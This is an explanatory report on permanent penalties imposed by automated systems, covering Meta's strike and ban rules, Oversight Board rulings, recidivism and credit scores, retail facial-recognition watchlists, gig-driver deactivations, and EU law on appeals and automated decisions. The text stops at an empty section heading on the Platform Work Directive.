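# Permanent penalties from automated systems and people's capacity to reform

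## How automated systems penalise people

An automated sanction is a penalty or loss of access that software imposes, or that a person imposes mainly because software flagged or scored someone. Social media companies close accounts this way, and ride-hailing and delivery companies cut off workers. Lenders refuse applicants based on a score. Judges see scores when they decide on bail or a sentence, and governments keep watchlists that airlines and border officers check names against. These penalties can last a day or have no end date.

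Should an automated penalty expire after a time, or be reconsidered, so that people who have changed can return? If so, which penalties should this apply to, and what would count as evidence that someone has changed?

Companies use different names for the same penalties. In this report, a *ban* closes an account with no end date; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls this "disablement", and other companies call it "termination" or "deactivation". A *suspension* removes access for a stated period. A *strike* is a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties. A *risk score* is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something harmful or costly.

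### From a score to a penalty

The process often begins with a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who do this work at online services, explains the steps using a hate speech classifier. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, which represents the model's confidence that the post is hate speech. The company picks a threshold, any score above it becomes a flag, and a rule attaches a consequence to the flag. In the TSPA's example, the service automatically removes any post that scores over 0.99 and queues any post between 0.8 and 0.99 for a human reviewer.

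Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent posts but misses more real hate speech in posts that the model scored as less certain. Companies may set the threshold by the rate of false alarms they will tolerate, or by how many cases their reviewers can handle. The same post could therefore be treated differently on the same service a few months later because the company hired reviewers or laid some off.

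Meta's system has the same parts. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and separate software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post outright when the model predicts a violation with near certainty, and less certain cases go to reviewers in an order that depends on how harmful the post looks and how fast it is spreading. Possible bullying typically goes to a reviewer because, according to Meta's *How review teams work*, whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other.

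Flags can come from sources other than classifiers. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, describes two simpler techniques. Rate limits stop bots by capping how quickly an account can post or do other things, and matching software compares new text, images and links with material that Meta has already found in violation. Users also report one another. Some flags are based on a person's associations. Under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, liking or saving a violating post can lead to a restriction or a ban, and so can belonging to a group that Meta removed for severe violations.

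So far the system has mostly dealt with posts, and an author whose post is removed loses only that post. The system penalises a person when a further rule turns the flag into a strike, a suspension or a ban. Outside social media, the equivalent is a refused application or an entry on a watchlist. A human may check the result at any of these steps, or at none. In March 2021, a bug at Twitter suspended people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". TSPA uses the incident to show how many people one faulty rule can affect at scale.

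### Meta's strikes and its two tracks to a ban

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a decision from June 2026, is the fullest outside description of one company's system. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and this was the first time the Board had examined a ban. The owner of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and the Board upheld the ban. The decision also describes how Meta closes accounts, either after they accumulate strikes or immediately after a violation that Meta considers "egregious".

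On the strikes track, Meta removes a post and then may or may not record a strike, depending on how severe the violation was, its context and when the person posted it. Meta's *Counting strikes* rules out strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, and for more severe violations in posts more than four years old. If Meta removes several posts at once without a notice for each, it may count them as one strike. What happens next on Facebook depends on the number of strikes, and Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives this ladder for most violations:

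| Strikes | Penalty on Facebook |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Loss of specific features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | 1 day without posting, commenting or creating pages |
| 8 | 3 days |
| 9 | 7 days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

A user who violates one of Meta's more severe policies can face extra restrictions from the first strike, such as a temporary ban on advertising or livestreaming. Meta closes an account once its strikes reach a threshold, and severe strikes have a separate threshold.

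Every strike expires after one year, so a person's place on the ladder depends on how often they break the rules, not on their lifetime total. Someone who earns a strike every two months stays at about six, because each new strike arrives as a year-old one expires, and never reaches even the one-day suspension. Someone who earns a strike every month passes ten within the year.

Meta also lets people who have committed a first, less serious violation remove the strike sooner by completing a short exercise about the rule, once in any 12 months. Between 12 January and 10 April 2025, more than 2.1 million Facebook users did so, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*. Nearly half of the Facebook users who answered the accompanying survey said they had not known the rule, and over a third said Meta had misunderstood their post. Either answer is easy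 to give after a penalty, so the survey is weak evidence of how many violations were accidental. The completion figures are more reliable. Over 80% of the Facebook users who started the exercise finished it.

Meta's pages give different thresholds for a 30-day restriction. *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, sets the threshold at ten strikes. *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, says that 30-day restrictions may follow after five strikes, and that Meta may close the account at that point if the violations are severe or frequent enough. The Oversight Board called the two pages contradictory. The person with six strikes in the example above would face a temporary limit on features under the first page, but could face a 30-day restriction or a ban under the second.

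Meta also counts strikes on Instagram, but it told the Board that it does not suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. The only timed penalty is a block on livestreaming, which lengthens with the severity of the violation and the account's history. The next penalty is a ban. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can livestream, so the block does not affect smaller accounts. In the Board's case, Meta had blocked the account from livestreaming ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the owner could still post during each block.

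On the egregious track, Meta can close an account after one post of child sexual exploitation material or one credible threat of violence, whatever the account's strike total. Meta told the Board that dealing in high-risk drugs and human exploitation can have the same result. Staff weigh these cases individually, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board considered far too broad to produce consistent decisions. The Board also found it hard to tell an "egregious" violation, which ends an account, from a "severe" one, which adds a severe strike. Strikes can still count on the egregious track, since Meta cited the account's strikes as a further reason for the ban even though the total had not reached the threshold. Meta's *Account Integrity* also allows the company to close other accounts that the same person owns, and any account that someone creates to get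 round a ban.

A newer case, which the Oversight Board announced on 2 December 2026, shows that an account can be banned for very little content. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. It had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer judged that the picture broke the rules. Meta then removed the picture, applied a severe strike and a feature limit, and banned the account. The Board's description doesn't mention a classifier. Although the case ended in the same ban, it was probably not an automated sanction by the definition at the start, because people both reported the account and judged it.

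In the first half of 2025, Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the European Union, 105.4 million of them by automated means. It also closed 43.7 million Instagram accounts, 40.4 million of them by automated means (Meta, 2025). Most of these closures fall under "account integrity", which includes ban evasion and networks of linked accounts, so presumably far fewer real people lost an account. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell puts the number of closures worldwide in the billions every year. He considers many entirely legitimate and many others inexplicable.

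It is hard to establish from outside how often a person reviews a ban. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems and said that people still make the final decision on appeals against account closures. However, many of the more than 750 public comments that the Oversight Board received described bans and rejected appeals that seemed to involve no human, with some rejections arriving within moments. The commenters could not see who or what had decided, and the Board called these experiences anecdotal. It asked platforms to tell users what part automation played, which would show whether a person was involved.

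### Scores in courts, lending and gig work

A recidivism score estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to break the law again. American judges and parole boards consult such scores when deciding on bail, sentences and release. The judge or board makes the decision and may disregard the score. COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, rates people from 1 to 10. The court sees the score, and the defence usually does too, but the developer has kept the exact weighting secret, although other tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment used before trial, have published weights. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, provided they also receive a written warning about its limits.

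A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments. The best-known American version, the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850, and lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Borrowers can see much more about how they are scored than defendants can. US law entitles them to copies of their credit files, and a lender that turns someone down because of a score must disclose the score and the main factors behind it, though the exact formula is private. A refusal is also narrower than a ban because it covers only one application, and the next lender uses a new score that reflects what the borrower has done since.

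Gig companies also close workers' accounts, and those workers lose their livelihood. A ride-hailing or delivery company may close a driver's account if their average customer rating falls below a minimum, its software flags their trips as possible fraud, or their selfie fails an automated comparison with the photograph on file. Drivers can normally see their own rating, but they often cannot see the fraud signals or customer complaint that led to the closure. What they have a right to learn varies by country.

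### Appeal, expiry and periodic review

A penalty can end, or end early, in three ways. An *appeal* is a request to reverse a penalty because it was wrong when imposed. *Expiry* is the end of a penalty or record after a period of time, without anyone having to request it. A *periodic review* is a scheduled new decision on whether a penalty is still justified.

Meta uses all three somewhere in its system. If an appeal shows that a post followed the rules, Meta restores the post and deletes the strike. Many appeals against bans also succeed. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, Meta received 3.8 million appeals over closed Facebook accounts and restored 861,537 accounts. On Instagram, it received 11.9 million appeals and restored 4.6 million accounts. Some of those restorations followed appeals made in an earlier period, so these figures give only approximate success rates.

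Strikes expire after a year, and suspensions normally last from one to 30 days. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023), these ordinary suspensions are meant to stop violations for a set time and deter later ones. Periodic review is much rarer. Meta introduced it in July 2024 to check whether the heavier penalties it had placed on public figures during civil unrest were still appropriate, explaining that users should be able to hear from political candidates. An ordinary user with a banned account may be able to appeal if the login screen offers another review, but Meta's published rules set no date for the ban to end or be reviewed again.

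## What makes a penalty permanent

A penalty is permanent for a person if it will not end on a set date, at a scheduled review, or through anything the person can do. The same ban can therefore be permanent for one person and not for another. Suppose a marketplace bans two sellers for fraud, one of them wrongly, and hears appeals only from people who say it made a mistake. The innocent seller can appeal and return, but the guilty one has no way back, even after ten years of honest trading elsewhere.

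Restrictions last for different reasons, and the reason determines what would have to change:

| Kind of permanence | Why the restriction lasts | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By rule | The penalty has no end date and no scheduled review | A different rule |
| By obstacle | A way out exists, but the person cannot reach it, for instance because the appeal form needs a login | Access to the way out |
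| By record | The penalty ends, but the organisation still counts it against the person | Deleting the record, or ignoring it after a time |
| By spread | Other services copy the exclusion | Every service lifting its own copy |

A single penalty can be permanent in several of these ways. Meta's bans are permanent by rule because they have no end date or scheduled review. A company can end that kind of permanence by changing its rule. YouTube, for example, now lets some banned creators apply for a new channel.

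### Indefinite suspension and the Trump ruling

A penalty is permanent when the company imposing it has decided that it will not end. This differs from an indefinite penalty, where the company has not decided, or has not said, when or whether the penalty will end.

The Oversight Board relied on this difference in its 2021 ruling on Donald Trump. On 6 January 2021, while rioters were attacking the US Capitol, Trump, then president, published two posts that praised them. Facebook (now Meta) restricted his Facebook and Instagram accounts and the next day made the restriction indefinite. People at the company, not an automated system, made that decision, but the Board's reasoning applies to any penalty without a stated end.

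The Oversight Board agreed that Facebook was right to restrict the accounts while the violence continued, but objected to the form of the penalty. Facebook normally suspended an account for a set time or banned it permanently, and this penalty was neither. The Board ruled that Facebook could not exclude a user "with no criteria for when or whether the account will be restored". A user under such a penalty cannot know what would end it, and the company has enough discretion to use the same power elsewhere to silence people whose speech has harmed nobody.

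The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a defined penalty, which could have been a permanent ban if that was proportionate. The ruling therefore only weakly supports the view that every penalty should expire. But the Board also wanted the new penalty to reflect both the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm. Unlike the gravity of a past act, the prospect of harm can change, so a company that bases a penalty on it has a reason to review that penalty later.

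A month after the ruling, Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years from 7 January 2021. Nick Clegg (2021), its vice-president of global affairs, announced the decision in *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*. At the end of that period, experts would assess whether the risk to public safety had receded. If it had not, Facebook would extend the suspension for another set period and keep reassessing. Repeated extensions could in theory have kept Trump off the platform for life, but each would have had an end date and a stated reason.

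The review had little to do with Trump's own conduct. Clegg listed violence, restrictions on peaceful assembly and other signs of civil unrest, all of which describe the state of the country, so Trump's suspension could have continued or ended regardless of how he behaved. A minority of the Board had wanted Facebook to satisfy itself, before reinstating him, that he had stopped making unfounded claims of election fraud in the way that led to the suspension.

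### When the record outlasts the penalty

When Meta announced in January 2023 that it would restore Trump's accounts, it still counted his past suspension against him by setting harsher penalties than other users face. According to DW's *Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts to be restored* (2023), any new violating post would bring a suspension of between one month and two years, whereas an ordinary Facebook user's first strike brings only a warning.

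Meta dropped the heavier penalties in July 2024, and The Hill reported that it had never used them. Meta mentioned this, but said it dropped them because Americans should be able to hear from presidential nominees on the same basis. So the record stopped counting after about 18 months, mainly because of an election. An ordinary user with a similar record could not expect the same relief.

Most penalties leave some record, but a record makes a penalty permanent only if the record never expires. Strikes on Facebook, for example, outlast a three-day suspension but expire after a year.

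Retailers are now building larger records of this sort. Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) describes the British supermarket chain's plan to adopt retrospective facial recognition and a crime intelligence platform called Auror. Retrospective systems search recorded images after an incident rather than turning people away at the door, but they could link a new incident to an old one for as long as the shop keeps the images.

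### A way out that the person cannot reach

In a public comment that the Oversight Board published in its 2026 case on bans, one user described how Meta suspended their Facebook account after software flagged an old post as child sexual exploitation. After the user appealed, Meta restored the account and the post and confirmed that the post had broken no rule. But the user's linked Instagram account stayed closed, and the user could not find a way to appeal. Instagram had sent no email about the closure and offered no appeal button, and support staff told the user to start an appeal themselves.

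Another commenter lost an Instagram account they had held for more than 15 years over copyright complaints. The rights holder later withdrew the complaints, and the user sent Meta the official retractions, but the account stayed closed. The process appeared to allow only one appeal, even when the facts had changed. Both stories come only from the users and illustrate how such an obstacle can arise, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

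In its decision on that case, the Oversight Board said that people who lose an account should still be able to see why and to appeal, for example through a status page that stays open to them. It also said that an appeal is not effective if the company puts the decision through the same automated process again. Such an appeal is not a way out under the definition above, because nothing the person writes can change the result. SMEX, a digital rights group, urged Meta to make appeals available for every violation.

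People can also miss a way out because they do not know about the penalty. This is a particular problem with shop watchlists.

### Shop watchlists and shared exclusion

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to keep suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest" out of its stores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company in December 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had put at least tens of thousands of people on its watchlist, generally kept their images indefinitely, and trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

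Software compared camera images of everyone who came in with the images on the list, and when it found a match, it sent an alert with an instruction to employees' phones. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. For some, it was to escort a pharmacy patient to the counter, so not everyone on the list lost access completely. For the rest, an entry worked much like a formally permanent ban. It was also hard to contest, because Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

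The list also affected people who were not on it. Over five days, one entry produced more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles, and staff asked some of the shoppers to leave. These people needed better matching, not an end date, because they had no entry of their own that could expire. The FTC's order now requires Rite Aid to delete biometric data within five years and to answer complaints.

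Facewatch, a British company, runs a watchlist that many retailers share. To report someone, a shop submits a witness statement, and Facewatch checks that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an unlawful act. No charge or conviction is required. When the person enters a participating shop, staff receive an alert and decide what, if anything, to do.

Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, in a version from April 2025, sets a retention period of up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident. The period is two years for incidents that involve weapons, or an assault that causes injury or a threat of one. No entry on the list is permanent by rule, but each new report restarts the period. If shops report someone in March and again the following February, that person can stay on the list for 23 months after the first report. By contrast, a new strike from Meta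 does not extend earlier ones.

Facewatch also removes an incident if the police find no crime, a court finds the person not guilty or the authorities drop the case. But someone who was never reported to the police has no such decision to show. They can ask Facewatch to correct or erase the entry, but they first have to know it exists. Facewatch relies on shop signs and its privacy notice to inform people. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Facewatch does not tell people when it lists them. One man rang the number on a shop's Facewatch poster and reached a recording that told him to send an email. He had to formally request his data to find out that the system had wrongly linked him to a theft.

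Facewatch is an example of spread because one shop's report can affect how other shops treat the person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the company and described the shared national list as a key element of the service (ICO, 2023). In practice alerts are more local. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that shops could share an entry within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. The ICO told Facewatch it had breached several data protection rules, including the one on how long to keep data, but closed the case without enforcement action after the company made or promised changes.

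The service has since grown quickly. Facewatch sent 252,943 alerts in 2024, 516,739 in 2025 and nearly 300,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update. One person can trigger many alerts, so these figures don't show how many people are on the list. Biometric Update also reported in July 2026 that Facewatch was planning to notify the police of some matches.

Because Facewatch holds one central list, deleting an entry should remove it for every shop. An exclusion is harder to undo when each company keeps its own copy, because the person has to persuade each one separately. The Oversight Board has proposed that social media companies share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. Its outline covers how to judge a threat's credibility and preserve evidence, but includes no expiry date or way for an account holder to correct an entry. Sharing would not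 automatically copy a ban, since each company could still make its own decision.

A ban can also extend to a person's other accounts with the same company. In the Instagram case, Meta closed other accounts linked to the same man, two of which had also targeted the journalist. Some commenters told the Board that Meta had closed their new accounts too, under its rule against returning after a ban. Because that rule applies the ban to the person, opening a new account does not end it.

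### Hard cases

If a marketplace suspends a seller for a year, and the seller earns their whole income there, they may have no savings, customers or business left when the suspension ends. It is clearer to call this suspension temporary, and possibly far too severe, than to call it permanent. If its effects made it permanent, a one-day suspension would also be permanent if it made someone miss a job offer. The year-long suspension already has an end date, so the seller needs a shorter or narrower penalty.

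A lifetime ban from one of a dozen similar food delivery apps would be permanent by rule, but it would do the person little harm. Good substitutes reduce the harm of a ban without shortening it, and the person loses them if the other apps copy the ban. People also disagree about what counts as a substitute. Clegg pointed out that Trump remained free to express himself by other means, but a month earlier the Oversight Board had called Facebook "a virtually indispensable medium for political discourse". The man whom Meta banned from Instagram in 2025 kept posting on other companies' platforms, but to a much smaller audience.

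A ban that ends only when the person apologises is harder to classify. A minority of the Oversight Board favoured something close to this in the Trump case, wanting users who seek reinstatement after a suspension to recognise their wrongdoing and commit to following the rules. Someone who did break the rules can end such a ban by apologising, so it is not permanent, even if they refuse out of pride or conviction. An insincere apology would also end the ban, so an apology is poor evidence that the person has changed.

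If a ban requires an apology and there is no separate appeal, an innocent person can return only by confessing to something they did not do. The definition should therefore count a step as a way out only if the person can take it honestly. By that standard, the ban is permanent by obstacle for an innocent person who will not lie, even though a guilty person can apologize and return the same day.

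## Appeal corrects errors, expiry allows for change

People who appeal against a ban usually argue that they did not do what the company accuses them of, or that the company misapplied its own rule. Someone who asks to come back years later may accept that the company was right on both points, but argue that they are no longer a risk.

These complaints call for different evidence. To decide an appeal, a reviewer looks at the post, who wrote it and the rule it supposedly broke. Those facts don't change, so a company that has decided an appeal carefully has little reason to reopen it unless new evidence turns up. Whether someone is still a risk depends partly on what they have done since the ban, so the answer may change from year to year. A single review a week after the ban would reveal almost nothing about it.

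Suppose a gaming service bans a 16-year-old for threatening other players. By 26 he has not threatened anyone for nine years. Even a perfect appeal system would uphold the ban, because he did make the threats. He needs the ban to expire, or a review that takes the last ten years into account.

YouTube separates appeals from requests to start again. A creator can appeal for one year after YouTube closes their channel, and a successful appeal restores it. After that year, a pilot programme lets some creators request a new channel. They start without their old subscribers but can re-upload old videos that follow the current rules. YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were, whether the creator has harmed its community, and whether they may continue to, which is the only criterion that concerns future conduct. The pilot excludes anyone who lost a channel for copyright infringement.

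Some complaints are harder to classify. A person may admit breaking the rule but argue that a lifetime ban was too harsh. That is still a complaint about the original decision, and an appeal can address it if the reviewer has the power to shorten the penalty. In other cases, the company may have since dropped the rule. YouTube judges appeals by its policies at the time of the appeal, so a creator can win because the rule has changed, even if the ban was correct when it was issued and the creator has not changed.

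### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service has one million accounts, and 1% of them, or 10,000, belong to people who break a serious rule. A classifier flags 90% of these people and 1% of the 990,000 innocent users. The service bans everyone the classifier flags.

Half of the innocent people appeal, and reviewers restore 80% of those accounts. Twenty percent of the guilty people appeal, and reviewers mistakenly restore 5% of those accounts. Three years later, 30% of the guilty people would no longer break the rule if they came back.

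| | Guilty | Innocent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Banned | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Appealed | 1,800 | 4,950 |
| Restored on appeal | 90 | 3,960 |
| Still banned | 8,910 | 5,940 |
| Still banned after three years, but reformed | 2,673 | not applicable |

The classifier classifies 98.9% of accounts correctly, yet 52% of the people it bans are innocent. This is a base-rate effect: innocent users outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many bans. Appeals overturn 40% of the wrongful bans, and the remaining innocent people either never appeal or lose.

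If appeals worked perfectly, all 9,900 innocent people would appeal, win and return, but none of the 9,000 guilty people would return, including the 2,700 who have reformed.

A better classifier does not help people who reform. If the service cuts false alarms to 0.1% and still catches 90% of violators, it bans only 990 innocent people, but 2,700 people still reform while banned. If it catches every violator, that number rises to 3,000. As detection improves, wrongful bans become rarer, and people who have changed make up a larger share of the people the service excludes without good reason.

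If every ban expired after three years, the service would readmit the 5,940 innocent people still banned after appeals, along with the 2,673 rule-breakers who had reformed. Expiry therefore works as a slow backup for appeals, although the innocent people would have wrongly lost three years of access and would return without being cleared. The service would also readmit 6,237 people who would break the rule again, or 42% of everyone returning.

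That last figure depends heavily on the invented reform rate. If 80% of the guilty had reformed instead of 30%, only 12% of those returning would break the rule again. A periodic review could in principle readmit the reformed and keep out the rest, but only if the reviewer had evidence of who had reformed.

### Why automated appeals repeat mistakes

A classifier normally gives the same post the same score each time. If the service in the example handled appeals by rerunning the model on the post with the same threshold, all 4,950 innocent people who appealed would lose. If it used a second check that also had a 1% false alarm rate but made its mistakes independently of the first, only about 50 of them would lose.

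The second check helps only as far as its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two models trained on the same labelled examples will tend to make the same mistakes. A person who sees only the post and the model's verdict, and has a few seconds to agree or disagree, may also repeat the model's mistakes.

Sometimes the original post does not contain the fact that matters. Some people who commented on the Oversight Board's 2026 case said that strangers had taken over their accounts and that Meta then banned them for what the strangers did. The classifier may have judged those posts correctly. The mistake was about who posted them, and rescoring the posts would not reveal it. To find it, the company would have to read the user's explanation or check where the account had logged in from.

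An automated appeal can still succeed if the company has since changed the model or the rule, or if its software uses information that was left out of the first decision. But a company that advertises a second look should be able to say how it differs from the first.

Skeadas, Ferentinos and three other members of the Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who work on online safety, recommend that a person review every permanent ban on "established, human-administered accounts" before it takes effect (*Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*). They would let companies close script-created accounts in bulk, because one person can create hundreds of them a second and human review is expensive. But the company must first decide which accounts belong to real people, and it presumably uses software for that too.

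Human review of appeals costs less than human review of every ban, because the owners of fake accounts mostly don't appeal. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 15.7 million appeals over closed Facebook and Instagram accounts in the European Union. If each appeal took five minutes and each reviewer worked 900 hours over those six months, reviewing them all would have required about 1,450 full-time reviewers, which a company of Meta's size could easily afford.

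### What a reversal rate can show

A reversal rate is the share of appeals that end with the company undoing its decision. Meta's European figures for that half-year, which appeared earlier as totals, give these approximate rates:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 43.7 million |
| Appeals | 3.8 million | 11.9 million |
| Accounts restored | 0.86 million | 4.6 million |
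| Restored, as a share of appeals | 23% | 39% |
| Restored, as a share of closures | 0.8% | 11% |

The Instagram figures are striking. Unless reviewers were very lenient, Meta wrongly closed several million Instagram accounts in the EU within about six months.

The number of restorations is a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, because some innocent people never appeal and others appeal and lose. The reversal rate does not measure how accurate the bans were. In the worked example, reviewers reverse 60% of the decisions that people appeal. If 60% of the guilty people appealed instead of 20%, the rate would fall to 41%, even though the classifier would be no more accurate and would ban the same number of innocent people. A low rate can mean that the bans were sound, that many guilty people appealed, or that reviewers approved whatever the software had decided.

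For this reason, YouTube's statement that it upholds most appealed decisions is hard to interpret. It could describe a system that makes few mistakes or one that makes many and rarely corrects them. To tell which, outsiders could take a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, and have independent reviewers decide each case afresh.

Surveys of the people affected avoid part of this problem because they include people who never appealed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of the workers said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said that the company later cleared them. If the answers are accurate, almost half of the deactivated workers lost access for something they had not done.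 But the survey relies on self-reports, and it may have missed people who lost their accounts for good and left the industry.

None of these figures counts people who were guilty and have since changed. The statistics include them as correct bans or rightly rejected appeals. A company that never made a mistake would have a reversal rate of zero, but it could still be excluding thousands of people who are no longer a risk.

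### The Digital Services Act

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022) is the main EU law on how online platforms treat their users. Most of its protections for people who lose an account deal with errors.

Article 17 requires a company that suspends or closes an account to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the company relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also give the penalty's duration where relevant. The Act does not limit the duration, so a company can comply by telling the user that the ban is permanent.

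Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient reason to think that the content broke no rule or that the user's conduct does not warrant the penalty. A user who broke a rule can therefore still argue that a ban was too severe. The platform must have qualified staff supervise these decisions and may not fully automate them. Some Meta users describe near-instant rejections, which would be hard to reconcile with this rule if they happened in the EU without human involvement.

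Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. Micro and small companies are generally exempt from both the complaints system and the outside dispute process.

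The six-month minimum makes sense for mistakes, since people usually find out quickly that they have lost an account. It is far too short for someone who argues that they have changed. The gaming service in the earlier example could close its complaints process to the banned teenager before he turned 17, and the Act would give him no later right to a fresh decision.

Article 23 comes closest to requiring that penalties end. It obliges platforms to suspend people who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and only "for a reasonable period of time", as quoted in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*. Platforms must judge each case individually and consider how much illegal material the person posted, what share of their posts it made up, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. They must also explain their suspension policy in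 their terms and conditions. An unsigned commentary, *Article 23*, describes the provision as a "cooling-off mechanism" that does not authorise permanent bans.

Platforms can still impose permanent bans under their own terms, according to the same commentary. Article 23 does not apply to harassment, spam or nudity that breaks a platform's rules without being manifestly illegal. Even for illegal content, the Act's introductory recitals leave platforms free to take stricter measures against content related to serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material. The position is less clear for repeated illegal posts that are less serious. A user permanently banned for these could argue that the platform had used its terms to avoid the "reasonable period" requirement.

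Users could also argue from Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. A lifetime ban for a minor violation might fail that requirement. But the user would have to show that the ban was disproportionate, whereas an expiry rule would end it without a challenge.

### GDPR Article 22 and the Uber cases

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automation more directly. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a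 human to intervene.

Losing a livelihood is a significant effect, and many of the leading cases come from drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch regulator handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low.

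CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, says the driver suspensions counted as automated decisions because no human took part at any point. Uber disagrees and has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said Uber's policies include human reviews. The regulator found that Uber has stopped the violations, so the two sides may partly be describing different periods.

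Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Human review could make a large difference in cases of suspected fraud, because a reviewer could find that a strange route was a detour around a closed road. It would help less for a driver with low ratings. Unless the reviewer can discount unfair ratings, they will find that the software calculated the average correctly and confirm the ban. A driver who has since become more careful or more polite also cannot show it, because nobody can rate a driver whose account is closed.

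UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an April 2021 order to reinstate drivers whom Uber had dismissed without further explanation or an appeal. The court treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions under Article 22 and annulled them. It ruled by default, without hearing a defence from Uber, so the case is a weak precedent. The drivers won because of how Uber had made the decisions, so the order did not establish whether any of them had committed fraud.

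A separate case tested what counts as human involvement. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków investigated each fraud signal by hand, and the court of first instance accepted that its staff were genuinely involved. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, reported that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found no example of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

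The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind its decisions so they could check whether it was accurate and lawful. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for research on working conditions, noted that the court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. According to WageIndicator, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about their "fraud probability score" in a parallel case. Data like this makes an appeal possible, because drivers cannot explain what the software detected unless they know what it was.

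The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its version would have replaced the general right with a list of situations in which companies may use fully automated decisions. It would also have let companies treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed signs that member states had dropped the change. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone.

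The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes negotiations over the final text as the next step. The present Article 22 applies until the new law takes effect. Other parts of the package could still affect drivers. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work.

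### The Platform Work Directive

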